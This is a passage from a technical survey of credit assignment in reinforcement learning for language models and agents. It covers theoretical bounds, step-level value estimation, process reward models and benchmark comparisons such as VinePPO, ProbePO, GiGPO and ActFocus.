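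Jia, Rakhlin and Xie note that for a language model, state-action concentrability essentially becomes the ratio for whole trajectories, because each state includes all the text before it. That ratio can grow very quickly. If a policy becomes 1% more likely to write each token of a 1,000-token solution, the whole solution becomes about 21,000 times as likely. Step rewards don't avoid this problem in general, since algorithms that use them also depend on C.

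A pretrained model can still have good coverage of one excellent policy. Suppose it solves a problem 25% of the time. A policy that produced only those correct solutions, in the same proportions, would always succeed and would write each of them four times as often as the model does. C would be 4, however long the solutions were. This case is favorable because Jia, Rakhlin and Xie give a more cautious algorithm whose bound depends only on coverage of the best policy. If the model succeeded once in a million attempts, C would be a million. For written solutions, the starting success rate may therefore matter more than the length. The calculation doesn't apply directly to agents, because some of their successes depend on luck in the environment that no policy can reproduce.

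It is harder to say whether language-model tasks resemble the hidden-direction problem. A program that fails a strict test suite gets 0 whether it has one bug or fifty, so the outcome may not show which attempts came close. Error messages or a reviewer's comments could supply that information. The theorem proves that such problems exist, but it doesn't prove that programming is one of them.

### Replaying a step and reading a log

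The theorems about totals concern whether a learner can find a good policy, but a developer may instead want to know whether a particular step helped. Zhang gives two results about when data are enough to determine this.

One positive result is that if a step and its alternative both start from exactly the same restored situation and continue in the same way, the average difference in return is an unbiased estimate of the step's effect under that protocol. The protocol includes how the alternative is chosen, which policy continues, how long it may run and how the result is graded. Changing any of these can change the effect. For example, an edit that helps a weak model finish a program may make no difference to a strong one.

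Even for plain text, feeding the same words back into a model may not restore its exact internal state. Zhang recommends repeating nominally identical runs to see how much their results differ by chance.

The negative result is that a text log may not even show whether a step helped or hurt. Suppose a computer agent sees a pop-up window in half its runs. It presses Escape whenever there is a pop-up, never presses it otherwise, and always succeeds. The log records the key press and the result, but not the screen. Two explanations fit:

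| Screen | What the agent did | Result | If it had done the opposite: explanation 1 | If it had done the opposite: explanation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pop-up | Pressed Escape | Success | Failure | Success |
| No pop-up | Didn't press it | Success | Success | Failure |

Under explanation 1, the pop-up blocks the task and Escape is otherwise harmless. Always pressing Escape would succeed every time and never pressing it would succeed half the time, so its average effect is +0.5. Under explanation 2, the pop-up is harmless, but Escape cancels the work when there is no pop-up, so its average effect is −0.5. Both explanations predict the same log, however many runs it contains.

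Recording the screen wouldn't solve the problem, because the agent never tries the opposite action on either screen. Zhang's conditions for learning from logs require that both actions occur in comparable situations and that, given the recorded situation, the choice is unrelated to anything else that affects the outcome.

The proof that equal credit is right on average still holds despite this result, because the training program uses everything the policy saw and the probability of the step it sampled. If the policy always presses Escape when it sees a pop-up, the gradient for that choice is zero, so the policy learns nothing from it but isn't pushed in the wrong direction. The result is a bigger problem for methods that assign credit afterwards from an incomplete transcript. Zhang also cautions that the two results don't show that any existing method meets their conditions.

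### Learning to check steps from verdicts alone

Outcome training can also teach a model to judge the steps of a solution it did not write. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to read a solution, write out their reasoning, label each step as valid or invalid, and give a verdict on the whole solution. The reward depended only on whether the verdict was right. GRPO gave the same credit to the reasoning, the step labels and the verdict.

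Their argument uses information theory. Let D be whether the solution is correct, Y the true step labels, X the model's internal representation before it starts reasoning, and Z the reasoning it writes. H(D | X) is the uncertainty about D that remains given X, measured in bits. I(Z; Y | X) is the information that the reasoning adds about the step labels. If the verdict is wrong with probability e, then

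I(Z; Y | X) ≥ H(D | X) − H(e) − H(D | Y, X),

where H(e) is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability e. The proof has two parts. Since the verdict depends only on X and Z, a low error rate means that Z supplies most of the missing information about D. That information must also be about Y, except for whatever uncertainty about D would remain if Y were known.

Suppose half of the solutions are correct and the initial representation doesn't help predict which ones. Then H(D | X) is 1 bit. An error rate of 11% subtracts 0.5 bits. If knowing the step labels would still leave 0.1 bits of uncertainty about the outcome, the reasoning must contain at least 0.4 bits of information about the steps.

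The bound is positive only if all three terms are favorable. The guarantee can therefore fail when

- the model can tell from a shortcut whether the solution is correct, without reasoning;
- training doesn't make the verdicts accurate;
- the validity of the steps says little about the outcome.

Fan and colleagues add that a weak model may be unable to express useful checks in its reasoning.

Even under favorable conditions, the theorem doesn't show that the model can locate an error. Reasoning containing only the correct verdict would satisfy the bound exactly, because learning that a solution is wrong gives some information about its steps. Identifying the first error among ten equally likely locations would take 3.3 bits, and a yes-or-no verdict supplies at most one bit.

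The evidence that models learn to locate errors comes from experiments. Training on only 3,200 labeled solutions raised a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model's ProcessBench score from 60.3 to 85.2. A version of the model without long reasoning improved from 63.8 to 77.7. When this version had to give labels without writing any reasoning, training raised its step score by only 0.7 points. Training it to solve problems instead of judging solutions lowered its ProcessBench score slightly, to 62.8.

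Gains were smaller on agent tasks, where the share of first errors that each of three models located rose by 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the looser connection between steps and outcomes. For example, an agent may fail because it never took a necessary action, even though every step it took was valid.

In another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the verdicts kept improving while the step judgments peaked early and then got worse. The researchers suggest that the model learned a shortcut. So better outcome scores don't guarantee better step judgments, even within one training run.

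### From available information to actual training

None of these theorems predicts how a particular network will behave after training on a finite set of problems. The bounds leave out constants, assume that the candidate functions include the true one or a close approximation, and often apply to algorithms that nobody uses for language models. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their general algorithm requires a computationally inefficient optimization. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie suggest that any practical advantage of process feedback probably comes from limitations of training algorithms. Even if they are right, developers still have to use those algorithms.

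*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves that a transformer can learn to take intermediate steps when the reward depends only on the final answer. The proof covers policy-gradient training of a transformer with a single linear layer on a task that requires following a path through a graph and can't be solved without intermediate steps. The network learns to move through the graph one point at a time, and this method also works on paths longer than those in training. The training data must include enough easy examples with short paths. As their share approaches zero, learning becomes infeasible, even though the reward is just as accurate.

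## Training experiments on mathematical reasoning

Many training experiments on credit assignment use mathematics problems, because the answers are easy to check and a model can resume a written solution from any line. By resuming a solution many times from the same point, researchers can measure a step's value without a critic.

### Measuring value with sampled continuations

To estimate the value at some point in a solution, the training program gives the policy the text up to that point, lets it finish the solution K times, and grades the answers. If the rewards are R₁ to R_K, the estimate is their average:

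V̂(sₜ) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_K) / K.

Kazemnejad and colleagues, who found that critics often can't pick the best next step, built VinePPO on this estimate. VinePPO samples continuations at the start of every reasoning step and gives each step the credit

Âₜ = rₜ + V̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ).

This is a critic's prediction error without discounting, except that success rates from sampled continuations replace the critic's predictions. Suppose 7 of 9 continuations succeed from the first eight lines of the algebra solution, 8 of 9 from the first nine, and none from the first ten, because line ten drops the minus sign. Line nine then gets 8/9 − 7/9 = +0.11, and line ten gets 0 − 8/9 = −0.89.

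The estimates are right on average because the continuations come from the current policy, but they are noisy. If the true value is 0.5, an estimate from nine continuations has a standard deviation of 0.17, and the difference between two such estimates has a standard deviation of 0.24. Many steps change the chance of success by much less than 0.24.

In the original experiments, as summarized by Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, VinePPO with nine continuations per step matched PPO's best accuracy in as little as a third of the time and also outperformed GRPO. The lead over GRPO didn't hold up well when Hu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) later compared the two methods on a 7-billion-parameter model in *ProbePO*. VinePPO averaged 17.3% over six benchmarks and GRPO 17.6%, though VinePPO was ahead on two of the six, including MATH-500, a standard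 set of 500 competition problems. VinePPO needed about 27,000 extra continuations per update.

Continuations can also supply training data for a process reward model. For Math-Shepherd, Wang and colleagues (2024) labeled each step by how often continuations from it reached the known answer, and trained a network to predict these labels. Scoring a new step then takes one pass through the network. The labels depend on the policy that generated the continuations, so they can become outdated as training changes the policy.

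In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label 800,000 solution steps as good, bad or neutral, then trained a reward model to predict the labels. When choosing among many sampled solutions, this model picked a correct one for 78.2% of 500 MATH problems. On recent science and mathematics exams it scored 72.9%, against 63.8% for a model trained only on final answers. The two models had different training data, but step labels also gave better results in a smaller experiment that used the same solutions for both. They deliberately left the model that wrote the solutions unchanged, so their results apply to selecting solutions, not to reinforcement learning.

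### Cheaper sources of step credit

PRIME, a method by Cui and colleagues, derives a reward for every token from outcome labels. It trains a second language model as a reward model alongside the policy and compares it with a fixed reference model. A token's reward is proportional to log(q/p), where q is its probability under the reward model and p is its probability under the reference model. If p is 0.2, the logarithm is +0.41 when q is 0.3 and −0.69 when q is 0.1. Training adjusts the reward model so that these rewards add up to a high total in correct solutions and a low total in wrong ones. PRIME is therefore a kind of return decomposition and has the same weakness, which is that many different ways of dividing the reward among tokens can produce the same total.

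Another idea is to tell the policy how its solution turned out and measure how each token's probability changes. He, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit*, tested whether these changes can be used to assign credit. They rescored 400 solutions twice, once after telling the model that the solution was correct and brilliant, and once after telling it that the solution was wrong and terrible. If the changes reflected credit, the two messages should have shifted each token's probability in opposite directions. But of the tokens whose probability shifted noticeably under both messages, 91% to 96% shifted in the same direction. The largest shifts were mostly on replaceable words such as "Wait" and "Therefore", while the probabilities of digits and operators hardly changed.

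In a training test, He and colleagues gave the model the correct answer and let the direction of the largest shifts decide whether a token got positive or negative credit. This reversed the sign of the credit for only 1.5% to 5% of tokens, but every run collapsed within about 30 updates into repeating words like "the". Their own method only slightly reduces the credit for tokens with large shifts. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 43.6% on AIME 2025, against 36.7% with GRPO after the same number of updates. The comparison doesn't count the compute needed to score every solution two more times.

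InT, short for intervention training, is meant for problems that the policy never solves, where GRPO gives every step zero credit. The model compares its failed solution with a reference solution, finds the first wrong step, and writes a replacement for that step alone. Yang and colleagues tried this on 334 problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed in all 128 attempts:

| Starting point for new attempts | Problems solved at least once | Average success rate |
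|---|---|---|
| After the original mistake | 29 | 0.07% |
| Just before the mistake | 31 | 0.07% |
| After the replacement step | 80 | 1.56% |

The first two rows are nearly the same, so the mistake barely mattered on these problems, and the policy would almost certainly have failed anyway. Even a perfect estimate of the mistake's advantage would have been close to zero, and training on it would have taught the model very little. The replacement helped because it brought in new information from the reference solution. When the model wrote a replacement without seeing that solution, it solved only 47 problems.

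InT then fine-tunes the model to imitate the sound opening lines followed by the replacement, and continues with ordinary GRPO. This reinforces the opening lines of a failed solution instead of penalizing them. On another set of 235 problems, the fine-tuned model solved 202 at least once, but only 162 when the training data left out the opening lines. Adding the rest of the corrected solution to the training data cut the number to 111, perhaps because copying whole solutions left the model less able to explore.

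After the GRPO stage, the model's accuracy on olympiad problems from IMO-AnswerBench was nearly 14 percentage points higher than the original model's. The test had 40 hand-picked problems, so this is a gain of five or six problems. The gain also can't be attributed to better credit assignment alone, because the reference solutions contain far more information than a final score.

ProbePO, from October 2026, samples continuations at only a few points. The policy generates eight solutions to each problem. Across all eight, ProbePO selects at most five breaks between reasoning steps, choosing those where the policy is most uncertain about one of the next eight tokens, and samples eight continuations from each. To reduce noise, it then pulls each point's estimated success rate toward the group's mean reward, as if four more continuations had succeeded at the group's average rate.

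Suppose two of the eight solutions are correct, so the mean is 0.25. The program selects a point halfway through a failed solution, and six of the eight continuations succeed. The adjusted value is (6 + 4 × 0.25) / 12 = 0.58, so the value rises by 0.33 in the first half and falls by 0.58 in the second. Dividing these changes by the group's standard deviation of 0.433 gives +0.77 and −1.35. ProbePO subtracts their average, −0.29, from each and adds GRPO's credit of −0.58, which gives +0.48 for the first half and −1.64 for the second. The average credit is still −0.58, but training now reinforces the sound first half of the failed solution.

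Hu and colleagues compared ProbePO with GRPO on three models after equal numbers of updates. ProbePO's average over six benchmarks was 1.7, 1.9 and 2.9 points higher than GRPO's. In separate runs, choosing the points at random lowered ProbePO's average by 1.3 points, and leaving out the pull toward the group mean lowered it by 1.2.

### Results at equal tokens and equal time

A method that samples continuations needs more computation per update than GRPO, so GRPO can run more updates with the same computation. Singh and colleagues measured this trade-off in November 2026 with 1,668 training runs on six models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They fixed the hypotheses and main comparisons of each study before running it. They tested step credit on four Qwen models, and a prompt-selection method on those four plus two Llama models.

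Most of the evidence on step credit comes from Qwen2.5-1.5B trained on hard MATH problems. Each update used eight solutions to each of eight problems. The program cut every solution at five fixed points, sampled four continuations from each point, and added the estimated change in value across each segment to GRPO's credit. After the same number of updates, this method scored 1.5 points higher than GRPO.

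But the twenty continuations per solution made up 91% of all generated tokens, because each was on average about half as long as a full solution. With a budget of 12.25 million tokens, GRPO made 584 updates, while the continuation method made 50 and finished 14.3 points behind.

Counting tokens overstates how long the continuation method takes, because a GPU can generate continuations in large batches and the program never trains on them. With the same number of tokens, the continuation method took 0.14 hours and GRPO took 0.43. Even when GRPO stopped after 0.14 hours, it was 7.8 points ahead of the continuation method. Singh and colleagues call this comparison exploratory because they hadn't planned it in advance, but GRPO led in all twelve pairs of runs.

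Fewer continuations narrowed the gap without closing it. The table shows accuracy minus GRPO's, in percentage points, over those twelve pairs.

| Continuations per point | Equal tokens | Equal training time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −14.9 | −7.8 |
| 2 | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| 1 | −6.8 | −2.2 |

The deficit at equal tokens was similar in other settings. With four continuations per point, it was 8 to 10 points on three Qwen3 models and 9.8 points on school mathematics. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, raising the limit on solution length from 380 to 768 tokens reduced it to 6.6 points. At the shorter limit, 73% of the model's initial solutions were cut off, so in every run the model was partly learning to finish within the limit.

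Those comparisons end early in training, when a method that improves slowly at first may still catch up. A further study therefore gave every method as much time as GRPO needed to use its full token budget, with the 768-token limit and eight runs each. The method with four continuations per point finished 3.3 points behind GRPO. A version that also trained on the continuations finished 5.2 points behind, because the larger updates took up most of its time. A version modeled on VinePPO and the method with one continuation per point each finished 1.1 points behind. For the one-continuation method, the 95% interval for the difference from GRPO ran from −2.8 to +0.5, so it may be as good as GRPO.

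Sampling more continuations wouldn't have helped much, because their randomness accounted for only about 4% of the average squared size of the update. Most of these methods add step credit to GRPO's equal credit and so keep its noise, which is a more likely limitation. The version modeled on VinePPO uses the value changes alone, which may be why it did relatively well.

Singh and colleagues also tried a simple critic, a linear predictor that takes the policy's internal state as input and needs no continuations. With this critic as a baseline, the policy scored 0.7 points higher than with GRPO when both used the same number of tokens. But fitting the critic added almost a quarter to the training time, and when both had the same training time, the policy scored 0.7 points lower than with GRPO.

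### Why a gradient test was misleading

A developer can check whether a method's updates point in a good direction before doing full training runs. Singh and colleagues took the update that step credit produces and removed the part that reweighting whole solutions could also have produced. They then measured the cosine of the angle between the remainder and a separate estimate of the direction that raises accuracy fastest. The cosine is 1 if the two directions are the same and 0 if they are unrelated.

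Credit from continuations scored 0.84. When the researchers shuffled the same credit among the steps of each solution, the score dropped to −0.01. A PRIME-style reward based on log-probability ratios also scored −0.01. That result is only weak evidence about PRIME itself, because the test used the policy in place of PRIME's separately trained reward model.

The high score didn't lead to better training. In a separate study with a higher learning rate, Singh and colleagues added the continuation credit to GRPO's credit, using various weights, and trained for 32 updates. Accuracy stayed within 3 points of GRPO's with a small weight but ended 12.4 points lower with a large one. In the large-weight runs, the cosine stayed between 0.97 and 1 while accuracy fell from 25% to 12%. The policy also became much more random, and its KL divergence from the starting policy was about 30 times as large as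 in the small-weight runs.

A cosine describes only the direction of an update. An update in a good direction can still be too large, and the best direction changes as the policy changes. The reference direction also came from sampled continuations, so a high cosine partly shows that two measurements of the same kind agree.

A second test accounted for noise and the number of tokens generated. It measured efficiency as the square of the expected progress along an update, divided by the update's average squared size. An update with four continuations per point was 1.56 times as efficient as a GRPO update, but only 0.145 times as efficient per generated token. The test correctly ranked one, two and four continuations. However, when Singh and colleagues used it to predict final accuracy, its predictions were 0.8 to 1.8 points too high on average, an error as large as most of the gains developers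 hope to find.

### Choosing prompts instead

Computation can also be used to choose which problems to train on. Since GRPO learns nothing from groups with identical rewards, problems that the policy solves about half the time should be the most useful. Before each update, Singh and colleagues used a linear predictor to estimate the policy's success rate on each of 24 candidate problems. They then trained on the six with estimates closest to 50% and two others chosen at random. Estimating these rates takes one pass over each prompt and no generated tokens.

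When a program selected eight problems from 24 candidates, training beat GRPO by 1.7 points on Qwen3-0.6B and 0.8 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B with the same number of tokens. With the same training time, the gains were 1.0 and 0.5 points. Both equal-token gains recurred in new runs and on problems that none of the earlier studies had used. Choosing eight of the same 24 candidates at random gave no gain, so the benefit came from which problems the program chose.

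Selecting from the same pool of problems gave no significant gain on the other four models, even though it always produced more groups with both right and wrong answers. Selection tended to help when the policy was likely to fail more than half of the candidate problems, because choosing problems it had about a 50% chance of solving then meant choosing easier ones. This rule correctly predicted the results of five of six further tests.

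The gain came mostly from faster learning. On Qwen3-0.6B, it shrank from 1.9 points to 0.5 when training ran twice as long. Doubling GRPO's learning rate on that model, without selection, also raised accuracy by 1.9 points.

### Why ProbePO's result differs

Hu and colleagues also compared methods at equal training time, and step credit scored higher. After 11.1 hours on the same hardware, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with ProbePO averaged 41.0% on six benchmarks, against 39.1% with GRPO. On MATH-500 the gap was 4.5 points. The closest of Singh and colleagues' methods uses a single continuation per point, sampling the same number of continuations but spreading them out.

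| | One continuation per point | ProbePO |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B-Base |
| Longest allowed solution | 768 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
| Continuations per eight solutions | 40 | Up to 40 |
| Points measured per eight solutions | 40, at fixed positions | Up to 5, where the policy is uncertain |
| Difference from GRPO at equal time | −1.1 points | +2.0 points |

Solution length could explain much of the difference. Updates from longer solutions are noisier, so step credit has more noise to remove. The continuation method trailed by less at 768 tokens, which fits this explanation, although the longer limit also let more solutions finish.

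ProbePO's choice of points probably explains less of its gain. The uncertainty score correlates only weakly with how much the next token matters (a rank correlation of about 0.27 in tests by Hu and colleagues). With randomly chosen points, ProbePO still averaged 40.1%, about one percentage point above GRPO's score in the equal-time comparison, though the two scores come from different experiments.

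The baseline may also have been too weak. Hu and colleagues ran GRPO with ProbePO's learning rate and other settings, and report no separate tuning for GRPO. A two-point gap is about what Singh and colleagues gained on one model by doubling GRPO's learning rate. The same change lowered another model's score by about three points, so a learning rate that suits one method or model may not suit another.

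Chance is another possible explanation, because Hu and colleagues don't report how much their results vary between training runs. Singh and colleagues saw a gain from prompt selection with Qwen3-1.7B in six pairs of runs, but it disappeared in eighteen new pairs.

The equal-time result also doesn't carry over to equal tokens. If ProbePO's points lie halfway through the solutions on average, 40 continuations use as many tokens as 20 full solutions, in addition to the eight solutions used for training. Continuations would then make up about 70% of the tokens, and GRPO could make more than three times as many updates with the same number of tokens.

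Researchers could settle the disagreement by running both continuation methods and GRPO on the same model at several solution lengths, tuning the learning rate separately for each, and repeating every run with at least ten seeds. They would need to report accuracy at equal GPU time and equal tokens. Shuffling ProbePO's credit within each solution would show whether the measurements matter or whether uneven credit helps for some other reason. If ProbePO's lead over a tuned GRPO grew with solution length and disappeared after shuffling, that would be good evidence for ProbePO's explanation.

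### When process rewards credit the wrong steps

Process reward models can misassign credit too, because a solution can look right at every step and still be wrong. Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which a model had to maximize

(wx + xy + yz) / (w² + x² + y² + z²)

for positive numbers. The model assumed that all four numbers are equal and got 3/4. The true maximum is (1 + √5)/4, about 0.81. Apart from that assumption, the solution was orderly and consistent, and the process reward model gave it 0.736 out of 1. The other wrong solutions to the problem also scored well, and the average for all wrong solutions was 0.643.

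Their remedy, outcome-conditioned centering, subtracts the average score of the wrong solutions from each wrong solution's score. The example solution keeps a bonus of 0.736 − 0.643 = 0.093. Correct solutions keep their full scores. Some wrong solutions still score higher than others in training, but the average bonus for wrong solutions is zero.

On MATH-500, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 74.9% with this method and 67.8% without the centering. DAPO, which used only the final answers, reached 68.4% with the same number of solutions per problem. So process rewards without centering did no better than outcome rewards alone. The comparison excludes the compute used to score every solution with a 7-billion-parameter reward model.

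Centering changes the average update, although Rezaei Ravari and colleagues argue that it only reduces noise. The average of ∇ log π is zero over all solutions, but over the wrong ones alone it gives the gradient of the chance of failure. Subtracting a fixed amount from the reward for every wrong solution therefore has the same average effect as adding that amount to the reward for every correct one. This strengthens the outcome reward, which may explain much of centering's benefit. Another of their experiments fits this explanation. It subtracted a single average from all solutions, right and wrong, which barely changes the process reward's average effect on the update. With four solutions per problem, that version scored 63.8% on MATH-500, against 74.1% for the full method.

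The method also combines a solution's step scores into one number and gives every token the same credit, so an unjustified assumption gets as much credit as the correct algebra that follows it.

In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (July 2026), Palandye, Glick and Kaul compared two rewards for training a model with only 0.5 billion parameters on school mathematics. The outcome reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The step-based reward was the share of steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for excess length. The model answered 63.7% of problems correctly after training with the step-based reward and 53.8% with the outcome reward, in one training run each.

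This gain can't come from crediting individual steps, because the step-based reward is also a single number for the whole solution. The gain probably comes from the extra information in that number, since the share of matching steps can still show which attempt came closest when all five attempts at a problem are wrong. Mixing the two rewards didn't always help. A mixture with 10% weight on the step-based reward reached only 49.3%, below the outcome reward alone.

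Higher accuracy also didn't mean better reasoning. Palandye and colleagues examined the solutions to 45 of the test problems and found logically well-formed reasoning in 56% of them before any training, 40% after training on outcomes, and 22% after training on step-based rewards. The model trained to match the reference calculations matched only 64% of them, compared with 79% for the untrained model. It also wrote much longer solutions, some of which repeated steps or contradicted themselves before reaching the right answer.

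## Training experiments on multi-turn agents

An agent acts in an environment, unlike a model writing out a solution. An item may be out of stock or a tile may be slippery, so the same action can help in one attempt and hurt in the next. It may also be impossible to return the environment to an earlier state, for instance after the agent has placed an order. The agent usually writes a paragraph of reasoning followed by a short command, and only the command reaches the environment.

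Most experiments use two simulators. ALFWorld describes a household in text and gives the agent up to 50 steps for chores such as heating an object and putting it away. WebShop imitates a shopping site with 1.1 million products, where the agent has to buy an item that fits a request, usually within 15 steps.

### A wrong turn that ends well

*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with two attempts at the same purchase. In the first, the agent searches, opens the wrong item, goes back to the results, opens the right item and buys it. In the second, it searches, clicks "next page" and never finds the right item.

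The rewards are 1 and 0, so the mean is 0.5. If we don't divide by the standard deviation, equal credit gives +0.5 to all five actions in the first attempt, including opening the wrong item, and −0.5 to every action in the second attempt, including the sensible search.

Training on the final outcome discourages a mistake that the agent later corrects, such as opening the wrong item, on average only if the mistake lowers the chance of success. If the agent always recovers, the outcome reward does not train it to avoid the mistake.

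### The echo trap

In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained agents on the total reward of each attempt, using both GRPO and PPO. They used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion parameters for three small games and a 3-billion-parameter model for WebShop. In two of the games, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and a choice between gambles, performance improved at first and then collapsed. In the gambling game, the model's reasoning was varied early in training but later repeated the same phrases. Wang and colleagues call this the "echo trap".

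When PPO was used on Frozen Lake, a game about crossing slippery ice, the spread of rewards fell sharply at step 40, an early warning that came well before the average reward collapsed at step 90. Once the gradients spiked, training rarely recovered.

Equal credit may contribute to the echo trap, because a stock phrase in a successful attempt gets the same credit as the winning move. But these experiments don't show that it is the cause, since PPO, which has a critic, collapsed too. PPO lasted longer than GRPO in the first two games, but GRPO was more stable on Frozen Lake. One effective remedy was to train only on the prompts with the most varied rewards, without changing how credit was divided. On Frozen Lake with PPO, keeping 75% of the data extended stable training from 100 to 140 steps, and keeping 50% prevented the collapse.

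*RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) explains a related failure without referring to individual steps. When all attempts at a prompt earn nearly the same reward, the reward contributes little to the update. Training usually also includes terms that keep the policy close to its starting point and its output varied. These terms stay just as strong, whatever the prompt, so the reasoning drifts toward templates that would fit any prompt. Entropy, the usual measure of variety, can stay high while this happens. The researchers detect the drift by checking whether the model finds a piece of reasoning more probable after its own prompt than after other prompts. Selecting prompts whose attempts earned varied rewards improved both this measure and task performance.

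### Many reasoning tokens, few action tokens

*Resolving Action Bottleneck* (He, Zhu and colleagues, May 2026) found that, before training, actions (commands) made up only 2.6% to 15.3% of the tokens that Qwen2.5 models generated in four environments. If every token counts equally, reasoning tokens dominate the update.

He and colleagues argue that most of the useful signal is in the commands. On Sokoban, a 3-billion-parameter model's uncertainty about its action tokens tended to be higher on prompts where its rewards varied more (a rank correlation of 0.54). Its uncertainty about reasoning tokens showed no such relation.

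This correlation doesn't show that the reasoning is unimportant. If the model writes "I should push the box right" before giving the command "Right", the reasoning has already made the command almost certain, so the command's advantage is close to zero.

Their method, ActFocus, gives reasoning tokens a weight of 0.1 and action tokens a weight between 1 and 1.5, with uncertain action tokens weighted more. In a 200-token response with 8 action tokens, this raises the actions' share of the total weight from 4% to about a third. The table shows success rates (%) with GRPO at the end of training and at their highest during training.

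| Task and model size | Equal weights, end | ActFocus, end | Equal weights, best | ActFocus, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, 3B | 0.0 | 23.2 | 17.8 | 23.2 |
| Sudoku, 1.5B | 15.8 | 79.5 | 70.9 | 80.9 |
| WebShop, 3B | 14.1 | 51.6 | 44.9 | 51.6 |
| Frozen Lake, 3B | 12.5 | 6.8 | 26.2 | 19.1 |

Much of ActFocus's final advantage comes from avoiding GRPO's late collapse. At their best points, the two methods were 5 to 10 points apart on the first three tasks, and ActFocus did worse on Frozen Lake. With PPO, ActFocus finished 10 to 15 points ahead on all four tasks at these model sizes. Giving reasoning tokens no weight eventually made WebShop training collapse, so they evidently need some credit.

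ActFocus doesn't distinguish good actions from bad ones. With GRPO, opening the wrong item and opening the right one would both still get positive credit in the successful shopping attempt.

### Comparing actions taken from the same state

GiGPO, the method that Feng and colleagues propose, compares actions without sampling any extra attempts. It relies on the fact that several attempts at the same task often pass through the same state, such as the same page of search results. The training program

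1. finds all visits to each state across a group of attempts, usually eight;
2. calculates the discounted return from each visit, so that a success counts for less the more steps it takes to reach;
3. subtracts the average return over all visits to that state, and in one version divides by the standard deviation;
4. adds the result to the GRPO credit for the whole attempt.

The two shopping attempts visit the results page three times in total. With a discount of 0.95 per step, the returns are 0.95 for opening the right item, 0.86 for opening the wrong one and 0 for "next page". Their average is 0.60, so the step credits are +0.35, +0.25 and −0.60. Adding GRPO's +0.5 for the successful attempt and −0.5 for the failed one gives +0.85, +0.75 and −1.10.

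Opening the wrong item gets nearly as much credit as opening the right one. The difference comes entirely from the discount, which favors shorter routes, so it isn't evidence that opening the wrong item lowered the chance of success.

The average return at a state estimates its value. Subtracting this average removes the effect of luck before that state, but not after it. The program also matches only the state of the environment, not the information the agent has gathered. On its second visit to the results page, the agent has already ruled out one item, so the two clicks aren't strictly comparable.

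Throughout training, at least 65% of states in ALFWorld had more than one visit. Early on, more than 20% had ten or more visits from only eight attempts, because the agents kept returning to the same states within an attempt.

GiGPO clearly beat GRPO in the original experiments. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) retested it on newer models and found a much less consistent advantage. The table shows success rates in percent.

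| Experiment | Model | ALFWorld, GRPO | ALFWorld, GiGPO | WebShop, GRPO | WebShop, GiGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72.8 | 86.7 | 56.8 | 65.0 |
| Feng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 77.6 | 90.8 | 66.1 | 72.8 |
| Jung and colleagues | Qwen3.5-2B | 84.1 | 85.8 | 42.5 | 44.6 |
| Jung and colleagues | Qwen3.5-4B | 93.8 | 97.0 | 45.7 | 40.9 |

The first two rows are for the version of GiGPO that divides by the standard deviation. Without the division, GiGPO did better on WebShop, at 67.4% and 75.2%. In the retest, GRPO already did so well on ALFWorld that there was little left to gain, but that can't explain the loss on WebShop.

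### Scoring each turn

Other methods score turns directly. Turn-level rewards, which Zeng and colleagues proposed for search agents in 2025, use automatic checks on intermediate results. If a search finds the right answer but the agent misreads it and fails, a check that looks for the answer in the search results can still reward the search. However, the developer has to know in advance what a useful intermediate result looks like, and an agent may learn to satisfy the check without completing the task.

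As Zhang describes it, SPA-RL instead uses a small network to give each situation a progress score from 0 to 1, and each step's credit is the change in that score. This adapts RUDDER's return decomposition to agents, so it too can reward the wrong step when its estimate is inaccurate. *T2SPO* (2026) uses an existing prediction model, without further training, to estimate progress from past successful attempts.

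A language model can also judge the steps after the attempt is over. In *AgentEvolver* (2025), it labels each step good (+1) or bad (−1), and the program combines these scores with the outcome reward. These labels are only the model's judgment, whereas hindsight credit assignment calculates how knowing the outcome changes the probability of an action.

The table applies these methods to the successful shopping attempt. It assumes progress scores of 0.3, 0.2, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0 after the five actions, and a judge that recognizes the mistake.

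| Action | Equal credit | GiGPO | Change in progress | Judge's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | +0.5 | +0.91 | +0.3 | +1 |
| Open the wrong item | +0.5 | +0.75 | −0.1 | −1 |
| Go back | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.1 | +1 |
| Open the right item | +0.5 | +0.85 | +0.4 | +1 |
| Buy | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.3 | +1 |

With progress scores, the detour and the return cancel out, so the agent gains nothing by going in circles. The judge's labels for the two also sum to zero, but a judge that approved of both would reward every loop.

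Jung and colleagues tested a judging method called CriticSearch, giving 75% of the weight to GRPO's credit and 25% to the judge's. With the 2-billion-parameter model, it averaged 54.3% across ALFWorld, WebShop and a question-answering task with a search tool, compared with 54.1% for GRPO. With the 4-billion-parameter model, it averaged 62.3%, compared with 60.1% for GRPO.

### When a rare action gets lucky

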